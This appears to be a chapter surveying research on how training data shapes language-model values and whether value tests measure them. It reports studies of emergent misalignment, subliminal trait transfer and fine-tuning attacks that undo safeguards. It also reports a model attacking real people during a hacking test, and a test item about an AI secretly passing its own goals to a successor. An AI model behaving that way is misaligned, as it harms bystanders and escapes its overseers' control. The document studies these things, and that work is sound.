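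The confirmed contradictions made up only 2.4 per cent of the training data. When Song and colleagues retrained the model on repaired data, its accuracy on the full test set rose by about half a percentage point. This small gain does not show that the remaining labels are sound. Comparing neighbours is unlikely to uncover a habit that most annotators share, such as choosing the longer response, because the neighbours would have the same fault. The method is therefore best at finding isolated errors, which are probably the least harmful kind.

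## Experiments that change the data and keep the model fixed

The direct test of the data-centric claim is to train the same model on two versions of a dataset and compare how the resulting models behave. If the training settings, the amount of text and all later training stay the same, any difference must come from the data or from chance.

Training involves random choices, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Repeating each run would show how much they vary. This is practical when fine-tuning a small model, but seldom when pretraining one from scratch. In one of the pretraining experiments below, each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100 chip, and the researchers made one run per version of the data. With only one run per version, a small difference between models is weak evidence that the data caused it, because chance could have produced it too.

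Deleting text may also make a model perform worse simply because it trains on less text, so researchers usually replace what they deleted with more text from the same source.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with and without text related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

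The pretraining data was too large to read by hand, so the team filtered it automatically. A language model listed suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents contained at least two of these terms, and the strictest filter removed them all. A milder version, used only on the last 50 billion tokens, passed these documents to a small classifier to separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

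The team tested the models on a public benchmark of four-option questions about virology and laboratory techniques. The questions are harmless in themselves, but answering them takes knowledge that a bioweapons programme would need. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, they hid the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and their scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

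Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models knowledge they had never had.

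Filtering has a large weakness, which is that the filtered models still made good use of a passage that contained the answer. A search tool could therefore make up for much of the knowledge they lack. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The fine-tuning attack also took only about 17 hours on two chips. The text is the expensive part, since the benchmark and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

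O'Brien and colleagues contrast their own finding with one that matters more for values. In two earlier studies, models pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful responses than models pretrained on everything. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or adherence to a set of principles. This is speculation, though it fits both sets of results. A model can't reproduce a laboratory method that none of its training text describes, but it can pressure a villager into accepting a wind farm without any training text about wind farms, because people try to persuade one another all over the internet.

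### What Moonshot's cut achieved

The Chinese company Moonshot ran a similar comparison on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 400 times as many parameters. Its launch post describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training (the stages after pretraining). Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training increased, although nobody had set out to teach hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

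*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from a test that used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and gave the model three attempts at each. A version trained without the cuts scored 90.5 per cent, the released model scored 81 per cent, and K3 scored 33.3 per cent.

Removing the security data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it cancelled only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the version that kept the data had gained over K3, or about one sixth. Most of the gain presumably came from getting better at coding in general. In this respect, hacking is more like a propensity than like factual knowledge of virology, because a model can assemble it from skills that appear throughout the training data. Moonshot also didn't change K3's original pretraining, so whatever K3 had already learned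 about security remained.

The cut met Moonshot's own standard. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. On Moonshot's test, the cut lowered the model's score from above that of a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash (85.7 per cent), to below it. An outside test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which models attacked simulated computer networks, was less reassuring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the released model performed about as well as a leading closed model from June 2026, a level no open-weight model had reached before.

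### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Language models learn about AI from novels, news and safety research, much of which describes machines that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that learns to expect such behaviour from an AI behaves that way itself when told it is an AI. They call such an effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

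They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, starting from the same unfiltered baseline as O'Brien and colleagues. For one model, they filtered out most text about AI, around 9 per cent of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other text. For two others, they kept all the data and added synthetic research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots, equal to about 1 per cent of the data. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

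The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can give it either the goals its developers specified or, secretly, its own. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in the 2,671 questions that came from articles and podcasts. They wrote none for the 1,503 questions that came from textbooks. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

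| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The article column alone is weak evidence. Each question had about 2,800 documents describing an AI that faced a similar choice and took the aligned option, so the model might score low mainly because it had seen the answers. The textbook column is better evidence because it shows that the documents changed the model's choices in situations they did not describe. However, the two sets of questions still resemble each other because the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both.

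Support for the self-fulfilling part of the theory is more mixed. Removing text about AI lowered misalignment on both sets of questions. Adding examples of AI behaving badly raised it by 6 points on the article questions but did not raise it on the textbook questions. The unfiltered data already contained many such examples, so adding another 1 per cent may have had little further effect.

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the documents they added often describe an AI that considers the harmful option, rejects it and explains why, whereas filtered data contains hardly any examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation. This result is consistent with the suggestion that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. On this evidence, a developer who wants a chatbot to treat the village fairly would do better to write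 examples of fair treatment than to try to filter every manipulative letter out of the web data.

Synthetic documents don't always work. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite their biology documents with false information and added these to the training data, hoping to deepen the trained model's ignorance. The documents gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess, and that thousands of separately falsified documents didn't teach them a coherent false belief. The documents about aligned AI, by contrast, all conveyed the same message.

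### The cost and timing of the added documents

The benefit came with some loss of ability. After post-training, the model trained with aligned documents throughout averaged 0.45 across seven capability tests, against 0.49 for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues call this loss minor, but scores fell further on two of the tests, from 0.85 to 0.74 on easy science questions and from 0.66 to 0.55 on physical common sense. With only one run of each model, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

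Developers may not need to add the synthetic text from the start of pretraining. When half a billion tokens of it were added in the last 1 per cent of the base model's training, 15.2 per cent of choices were misaligned after post-training, compared with 13.2 per cent when eleven times as much was added throughout. A team could therefore test several versions of the text on a finished model instead of pretraining a new one each time, which would also make it easier to do the repeated runs that this experiment lacks.

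The experiment's results cover only a narrow part of value alignment. The aligned option is usually to be honest or to accept human control, and a language model decided which option counted as aligned. None of the questions tests what a model should do when people disagree. Documents that made a model honest about its goals would not settle whether it should favour cheap electricity or leaving a ridge empty. Tice and colleagues say that choosing the values is beyond the scope of their work.

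### A thousand good examples

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary both the quality and the quantity of the data. The best-known example is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of comparisons. The paper's explanation is that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to teach it what style to use in its answers.

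The same paper varied the data for a smaller model. Filtering a set of online questions and answers for quality raised the graded quality of the model's responses, but making the filtered set up to 16 times larger did not. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result after using ChatGPT's grades to cut a set of 52,000 machine-written examples to about 9,000. A model trained on the smaller set beat the same model trained on the full set, though other language models did much of the judging.

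Developers still use far more than 1,000 examples for post-training. In 2026, Tice and colleagues used an ordinary open recipe with 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety. Modern chatbots have to solve mathematics problems, follow complicated instructions and refuse harmful requests that are disguised in many ways, and learning a consistent tone does not give them these skills.

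Values resemble a style in some ways and a skill in others. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a chatbot to set out both sides of a dispute politely, but they can't cover the situations in which values conflict. In the Anthropic data that Obi and colleagues labelled by hand, justice and rights accounted for 3.1 per cent of records, so a random selection of 1,000 would contain about 31 of them. A set of 1,000 examples from a few writers also can't represent how a population disagrees, however well they write. Quality matters more than quantity when the extra records repeat what the model has already learned, but records from people or situations missing from the dataset add new information.

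### Narrow data with broad effects

A small dataset of bad examples can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the response contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored.

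The most informative part is a control in which the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user said the code was for a computer security class. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Only the reason for writing the flawed code differed, so the original dataset apparently taught the model to be the kind of assistant that harms its users, and the control dataset taught it to help a teacher.

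An auditor who graded only the responses would give the two datasets the same score. A record's prompt, instructions and purpose are therefore part of the value data, which is another reason to keep them. For example, a one-sided letter against the wind farm is good help for a villager who asked for one, but manipulation if the villager asked for a neutral summary.

Better pretraining data does not seem to prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about aligned AI did not protect a model against it. According to their paper, the best defences act late in training. One of them, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during fine-tuning that openly asks for the bad behaviour, so the model learns it as a response to that instruction instead of as a general habit. This resembles the control with the security class.

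### Harmful data that looks harmless

A programmer could find the flaws in the emergent misalignment data by reading the code, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes data with no flaws for a reader to find. The researchers gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before fine-tuning.

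Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. When the teacher was a misaligned model, the researchers also removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions nearly 10 per cent of the time.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the teacher's altered parameters leave slight statistical traces in everything it writes, and that the lists contain no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. Imitating those traces pulls a student with the same starting parameters towards the teacher. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this mathematically for a single small training step.

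Inspecting records one by one can therefore miss harmful data entirely, because each list of numbers is harmless on its own and the harm comes from the source of the lists. Asking a model to look for the trait also failed, as did showing it many of the lists as worked examples. Audit methods like that of Song and colleagues can find a label that contradicts its neighbours, but not a trait that emerges only when a model is trained on the data.

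Recording where the data came from offers better protection. A builder who knows which model generated each synthetic example can avoid training a close relative of that model on it, or can first check that model for unwanted traits. In the pretraining experiment of Tice and colleagues, models from several other families generated the synthetic documents, so this kind of transmission is unlikely to explain their results. The risk is more realistic for the many developers who generate data with an earlier version of the model they are training.

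### Flipping suspect preference labels

The clearest test of the audits' main claim, that many labels are wrong, comes from preference training. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and TL;DR, a collection of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. For each dataset, they trained a reward model on all the original labels, used it to score the same pairs, and flipped the label wherever the rejected response scored higher. This changed 25 per cent of the helpful-harmless labels and 20 per cent of the TL;DR labels.

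The researchers then trained a model with 3 billion parameters twice using direct preference optimisation, once on the original labels and once on the flipped ones. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each trained model with the model before preference training. A score of 50 per cent means the preference data made no difference.

On the helpful-harmless data, the original labels gave a win rate of 51.0 per cent and the flipped labels 55.7 per cent. About 160,000 human choices therefore had almost no measurable benefit until a model flipped a quarter of them. On TL;DR, the rate rose only from 59.4 to 60.2 per cent. With about 4,000 test prompts, the sampling error on each figure is about 0.8 points, so this smaller gain could easily be chance. People have a firmer basis for judging a summary than a conversation, which may be why there was less to correct.

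In the audit by Yeh and colleagues, relabellers also preferred the rejected response in 25 per cent of their pairs, but those are not necessarily the same pairs as the 25 per cent here. Xu and colleagues did not ask anyone whether the flipped labels were wrong. They infer from the trained model's higher win rate that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled.

Removing minority preferences could explain these results just as well as removing errors. A reward model learns the most common pattern in its training data, so the labels it rejects include both mistakes and the choices of people with unusual preferences. In the village example, it would flip every vote for the less popular response. The flipped data are easier to learn from because the labels no longer conflict. A model trained on them will also win more comparisons if the AI judge shares the majority's preferences.

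### Asking people only about the hard cases

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues tested how to spend a limited budget for human labels, using the flipped labels as the correct answers. Their method starts from a dataset labelled by GPT-4o.

1. Train a reward model on the current labels.
2. Rank all the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels.
3. Flip the labels at the very bottom, where it disagrees most.
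4. Send the pairs just above these to people.
5. Train a new reward model on the human labels, counted several times over, together with the labels it agrees with most, and repeat.

The table compares the win rates. The random method sends the same number of pairs to people, but picks them by chance.

| Source of the labels | Helpful-harmless | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
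| GPT-4o, plus random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus selected pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Selecting the pairs clearly beat choosing them at random, with "human" labels needed for only 6 to 7 per cent of the data. This is good evidence that human labels are more useful on hard cases, but weaker evidence that the method matches human judgement, because no new human labels were collected. The "human" labels came from the stored datasets, after a reward model had already altered a fifth or a quarter of them. Such labels are naturally easy to reproduce with a method that relies on reward models.

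The selected labels outperformed the full set they came from. Xu and colleagues attribute this to cleaner training data, and they may be right. But consistency isn't enough for a value dataset, because people disagree on the hard cases. Counting one person's answer to each of these cases four times gives a few annotators great influence over questions that others might have answered differently.

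### A committee of reward models

Another weakness of relying on one reward model is that its mistakes are partly random. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), whose approach Xu and colleagues adapted, uses several reward models to score each pair. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, averaged across the models, shows how well the rest of the data support the label. Training a reward model on the pairs with the lowest averages made it worse, and flipping those pairs' labels helped.

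A majority vote among reward models helps to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose each of three models misjudges 20 per cent of pairs. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 per cent of pairs, about half the error rate of a single model. If they all misjudge the same pairs, the vote is still wrong on 20 per cent, and the models' agreement makes those errors look more certain.

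Reward models trained on the same labels will share any biases in those labels. A committee of models trained on different people's choices would be more independent. If their judgments of a pair differed depending on whose choices they were trained on, that would also suggest that people disagree about the pair and that it should keep both labels.

### How tuning narrows the range of values

Ordinary post-training can make a model more uniform even when nobody flips labels to make the dataset more uniform. In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained models from three model families with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to give a good answer to each request. Instruction tuning helped the models use what they already knew, but made them worse at adapting to patterns that went against their habits.

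Pretrained and instruction-tuned models behave differently when a question has many legitimate answers. Suppose a developer shows a model ten of one villager's judgements about the wind farm and asks it to predict the eleventh. A pretrained model tends to continue the pattern in those judgements, while an instruction-tuned model is more likely to give the answer it would give to anyone. This tendency also narrows the instruction-tuned model's range of answers if a developer uses it to simulate the whole village.

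Sorensen and colleagues also addressed this problem by changing the data. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individual people's preferences and plain numerical distributions. In each task the model sees several examples from one source and must predict more, so it is trained to match the spread of answers rather than find the best one. On datasets not used in training, the resulting models often adapted better than both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions, and covered more of the valid answers.

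The form of the training records may help explain why the five country models trained on PLURAL ended up so alike. A preference pair trains a model towards one response and away from another, whereas from answers grouped by person a model can learn that people differ. If a developer wants a model that can represent a divided population, the form of the records matters as well as their accuracy. However, a model that can imitate any value profile is also dangerous, because it can imitate profiles that nobody should want a chatbot to adopt.

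### Small models and later training

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading systems. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their baseline model got half the biology benchmark questions right. Tice and colleagues could test only single choices between two options, because their models were too weak to work as agents. A model that picks the honest option in a questionnaire might still deceive someone during a long task, and a more capable model might recognise the questionnaire as a test.

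Model size could change the results in either direction. Larger models may use the remaining data to infer facts that were removed, as Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have done with hacking skills. But Tice and colleagues cite evidence that tendencies from pretraining become more persistent as models grow, which would make early data more important.

Later training also weakens some effects. Before post-training, the documents about aligned AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions by 36 percentage points. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the difference was 25 points (9 per cent with the documents and 34 per cent without). That is still large, but the post-training was light by commercial standards, with no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and few examples aimed at deception or power-seeking. Surprisingly, the model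 trained on documents about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, perhaps because post-training corrects a behaviour more easily when the model has a clear representation of it.

A developer who measured these models straight after pretraining would therefore have ranked two of them in the wrong order. The useful comparison is between models that have been through all the training that users' versions receive, and developers need to repeat it whenever any stage of that training changes.

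## Whether value tests measure values

Each of these experiments uses a test score to evaluate a model. Tice and colleagues counted choices in a questionnaire, and Agarwal and colleagues had an AI judge grade answers to dilemmas. Such a score supports a conclusion about values only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. A questionnaire on fairness might instead measure how well a model follows instructions, or which numbered option it tends to pick when unsure.

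### Five checks for a value test

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. For values in language models, it amounts to five checks.

| Check | How to run it | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | Reword the question, reorder the options, ask again | The model's top value changes |
| Stated values match choices | Ask about a value, then set a task in which it matters | A model that rates honesty highly deceives a customer |
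| Agreement with people | Have people answer or grade the same items | The score rises, but people notice no improvement |
| No leakage | Write new questions that the model can't have met in training | The model does well only on published questions |
| Fair coverage | Include people, languages and disputes from different cultures | Results from a few rich countries pass as universal |

A value test needs stable answers to measure a model's values, but stability is not enough. If a model always picks option 2, its answers are stable but provide no evidence about its values.

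Many published tests do poorly on such checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8 per cent used a contested definition. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, for example with "harmlessness". Only 53.4 per cent of all the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better counted as evidence. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers' judgements varied, with an average kappa of 0.52 on 46 papers that two people read.

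### Reversing the answer options

Suppose a developer asks a model how important three things are in the village's decision about the wind farm: cheap electricity, an untouched landscape and local ownership. The model chooses among four options, from "very important" (1 point) to "not at all important" (0 points). The developer asks each question many times and averages the points.

The model sometimes picks the first option regardless of what it says. It does so in 40 per cent of its answers about electricity, 10 per cent of those about landscape and none of those about ownership. Its other answers about electricity average 0.50. Electricity therefore scores 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70 when "very important" is listed first, and 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30 when the options are reversed.

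| Value | Without the habit | "Very important" first | "Not at all important" first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap electricity | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Untouched landscape | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Local ownership | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Reversing the options moves electricity from first place to last. Averaging the two orders restores the right ranking here, but it won't always, because the habit of picking the first option pulls the average towards 0.50. If the model picked the first option out of habit 40 per cent of the time, a value that would otherwise score 0.90 would average 0.74 and rank below a value that scored 0.80 in both orders.

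Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found effects like this in five leading models of the time. They used 180 survey questions with answers from people in 15 countries, reversed the order of the options, and varied whether the model replied with a number or with the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so a researcher who used only one format could easily mistake a formatting effect for a cultural leaning.

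The researchers also tested choices by having models compare cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Telling the model that it was a career coach or a job applicant, instead of a hiring manager, also changed them on three. These changes to the prompt are less trivial than reversing a list, since a person who has to give reasons may judge differently too. But the results mean that one hiring test can't establish which culture a model favours.

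An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they made the model choose between countries, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison. Because the ranking disappeared when the model could decline to choose, it is poor evidence of a deep bias. The model might still have a slight leaning that matters in tasks where it has to choose.

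### When noise exceeds the differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared this kind of instability with the differences between models. They gave 12 models ten questions that social scientists use to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis of the map runs from survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. The researchers used 30 versions of the instructions, in neutral, friendly and combative tones, and repeated one version ten times. For each model and question they calculated:

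noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over rewordings)/(spread between models' average answers)

If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 over repeats and 0.8 over rewordings, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is (0.4 + 0.8) / 1 = 1.2. When the ratio is above 1, a single run of the question can't reliably distinguish the model from the average model. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42 per cent). For GPT-4o, it was above 1 on six of the ten questions.

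The 42 per cent is probably a little too pessimistic. Independent sources of noise partly cancel, so the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example this gives √(0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.89, below the threshold. Averaging over many prompts would also reduce random noise, but it would not remove the effect of tone, because both the friendly and the combative instructions tended to push models towards self-expression and secular-rational values. Changing the tone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

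The broad result was more robust than the models' exact positions on the map. With neutral instructions, all ten models that the researchers could place fell in the self-expressive half. They couldn't place the other two because those models refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable. The map therefore leaves out models that avoid the most divisive questions, even though avoiding them is also a way of handling values.

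### Comparing models with people in four settings

*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models agreed with 112 people by giving both the same questionnaire about 56 of Schwartz's values. The people lived in seven countries, and each considered one of four settings: healthcare, education, collaborative writing or public-sector decisions. The researchers asked the models each question in eight wordings and averaged the answers, which guards against some of the instability described above.

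The best model, DeepSeek-R1, had an average F1 score of 0.529 out of 1 for agreement with people. All five models did worst on India. These scores may make the disagreement look larger than it was. The researchers coded "agree" as 0 and "disagree" as 1, so F1 probably measures how well a model identifies the values that people reject. If people reject 10 of the 56 values and a model rejects 20, including 8 of those 10, its F1 is 2 × 8/(10 + 20) = 0.53, even though the model and the people agree on 42 of the 56 values, or 75 per cent.

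The wording of the questionnaire matters even more. An earlier version of the paper, *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), shows that the question was whether an AI assistant in the scenario should align with each value. One of the main findings is that people often endorsed national security while models largely rejected it. But a model may only have disagreed that an assistant in a doctor's surgery should concern itself with protecting the nation. Some participants reasoned in the same way, calling wealth and enjoying life irrelevant to an AI. The test therefore measures opinions about what AI assistants should do, which are useful to know but are not the values of the people or the models themselves.

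Shen and colleagues conclude that values shift between settings. This is plausible and fits the case for context-specific values, but the study is too small to show it well. Only four people answered for each combination of country and setting, and nobody answered for more than one setting. A difference between healthcare and education could therefore reflect differences between the respondents. Asking the same people about all four settings would remove this problem.

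### Checking a model against itself

A consistency test doesn't need people to supply the right answers. *VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply 158 value principles the same way when they write a response as when they judge one.

1. Give the model a principle, such as physical safety, and ask for a user's question with a response that either complies with the principle or violates it.
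2. Clear the conversation.
3. Show the same model the case and ask whether it complies.
4. Count how often the judgement matches what the model was asked to write.

GPT-5.1 matched in 99.8 per cent of cases in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct in only 71 per cent. The raw figure can mislead because some models avoided writing violations. Fewer than one in ten of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's cases were violations, and its raw score was 90.2 per cent. When the researchers gave compliant and violating cases equal weight, its score fell to 50.9 per cent, about what a model would get by calling everything compliant.

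Wu and colleagues then audited 200 of the mismatches. The model had failed to write the kind of case requested in 82 per cent of them, and had reversed its judgement in only 15 per cent. A low score therefore mostly reflects the model's difficulty in writing violations on request, which may come from weak skills or from safety training. Neither is what most readers would call inconsistent values. The audit is a good example of a validity check because it changes how the score should be interpreted.

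Even a perfect score would show only that a model is consistent. A model that applied a cruel principle the same way every time would get 100 per cent. For a harder set of 710 ambiguous cases, Wu and colleagues did need outside answers, and they kept only the cases on which three leading models agreed. A score on that set therefore partly measures how similar a model is to those three.

### Holding a position under pressure

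*ABench* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same laboratory and also uses 158 values, under almost the same three headings. Ten graduate students in political theory wrote its 2,895 open-ended Chinese questions by hand. Each question gives the model a role, such as diplomat or doctor, and contains a false premise or logical trap meant to draw the model away from the value being tested. Another model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, turned the students' reference answers into scoring criteria and graded the responses from 0 to 100.

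Of the 16 models tested, 14 averaged below 60 across the three groups of values. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far ahead with 86.8. GPT-5.1 averaged 46.6, despite its near-perfect consistency in the study by Wu and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a model can recognise a violation when asked directly and still miss one inside a persuasive story. Either score alone would give a developer the wrong impression of how well the model handles the listed values.

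The averages also don't show how the models failed. Nearly three quarters of GPT-5.1's responses scored 0 or at least 90, so it usually either avoided the trap or fell into it, with few responses in between. The test can't show whether a model that fell in lacked the value or didn't notice the trap. Asking about the same dispute without the trap would help distinguish between these explanations.

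Doubao-Seed-1.6 was also one of the models tested, so it could have favoured its own answers. Yang and colleagues had two other models regrade six of the models on 15 per cent of the questions, and the ranking stayed the same. This eases the concern about the grader but does not address a problem with the reference answers, which had to take a firm stance. A model that set out both sides of a real dispute could therefore lose marks. A survey of the Chinese public would show how widely people share the students' positions.

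### Whether models have values at all

These tests assume that a model has values to measure. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models do have values, which it defines as a stable structure of preferences that appears across varied contexts. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. Because answers vary from run to run, they treated each model's answers as a distribution and compared it with the distribution of answers from about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, using Schwartz's ten values.

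The models clustered in a narrow region. Most were further from the nearest country than the two most distant countries were from each other (0.484). Differences in average answers accounted for about 92 per cent of the squared distance. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less than the population of any country.

Comparing models with countries may make the models look stranger than they are. One person's repeated answers would also vary less than a whole nation's, and many people are further from their own country's average than that average is from another country's. It would be more informative to compare models with how far typical individuals are from their own country's average. The finding that models cluster together doesn't depend on the comparison with countries, and is stronger.

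It is less certain that clustered answers reflect values. Part of the evidence that models fluctuate around a fixed stance comes from a task in which they predicted the emoji in a tweet, which has little to do with values. A value should also help to predict what a model does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a test of its hacking skills, tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. A questionnaire would have missed this behaviour, because in simulated repeats the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

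### Few shared scenarios and few people

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment published up to November 2023 and analysed 85 in full. Most evaluations relied on simulations or theoretical proofs. Researchers usually invented a scenario for each paper or reused one of their own, and the review found no reliable baseline scenarios for comparing methods. Few researchers ran tests with people, and those who did mostly wanted to model the participants' preferences. Only two studies had people assess a system's alignment or work with the system.

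One person did all the coding, and the search ended before most of the tests of language models discussed here were published. More tests have appeared since then, but they still lack common scenarios. Shen, Wu and Yang and their colleagues each wrote or generated their own scenarios, so nobody can tell whether a method that improves one score would improve the others. McKinlay and colleagues suggest a baseline that would work for many systems, which is to test whether an agent can recover a person's known values by interacting with that person.

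Good scenarios for testing values are hard to write. In one published game, an agent has to learn to throw a rubbish bag towards a bin and not into another agent's path. Almost everyone agrees on the right answer, which makes the game easy to score but unable to distinguish between value systems.

### The answer-key objection

A moral benchmark might include the question of whether a village should accept a wind farm, with "yes" marked as correct. A model that answers "no" is mistaken only if "yes" is the right answer, and somebody had to decide that it was. According to the answer-key objection, every moral benchmark has this problem, so a model's score measures its agreement with whoever wrote the key.

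The objection doesn't require moral relativism. Even if there is a right answer about the wind farm, the benchmark's builders need a reason to believe they have found it. Agreement among annotators isn't enough, since they may share a blind spot. There is no procedure for weighing a landscape against an electricity bill comparable to settling a disputed sum by calculation.

The objection is much weaker in cases where hardly anyone disagrees. A tester doesn't need a theory of ethics to mark a model down for helping with a burglary. Benchmarks of such cases are useful for catching gross failures, but most of the difficult choices in value alignment involve cases where people do disagree.

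One reply is to score a response's reasoning rather than its conclusion. A grader could check whether the response gets the facts right, considers everyone affected and applies its principles evenly. Two models could then reach opposite conclusions about the wind farm and both score well. But the grader still has to decide who counts as affected and which considerations matter, so the value judgements are now in the scoring criteria instead of the answer key. Good written reasoning may also have little to do with what a model does.

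Another reply is to score answers against the views of a stated group. "Should the village accept the wind farm?" becomes "What do the villagers think?", which a survey can answer. Yang and colleagues similarly name the value system behind their reference answers, though they rely on experts rather than a survey. Naming the group or value system makes the claim testable, but a high score no longer implies that the answers are good, since a model that matched a population's tolerance of bribery would score well.

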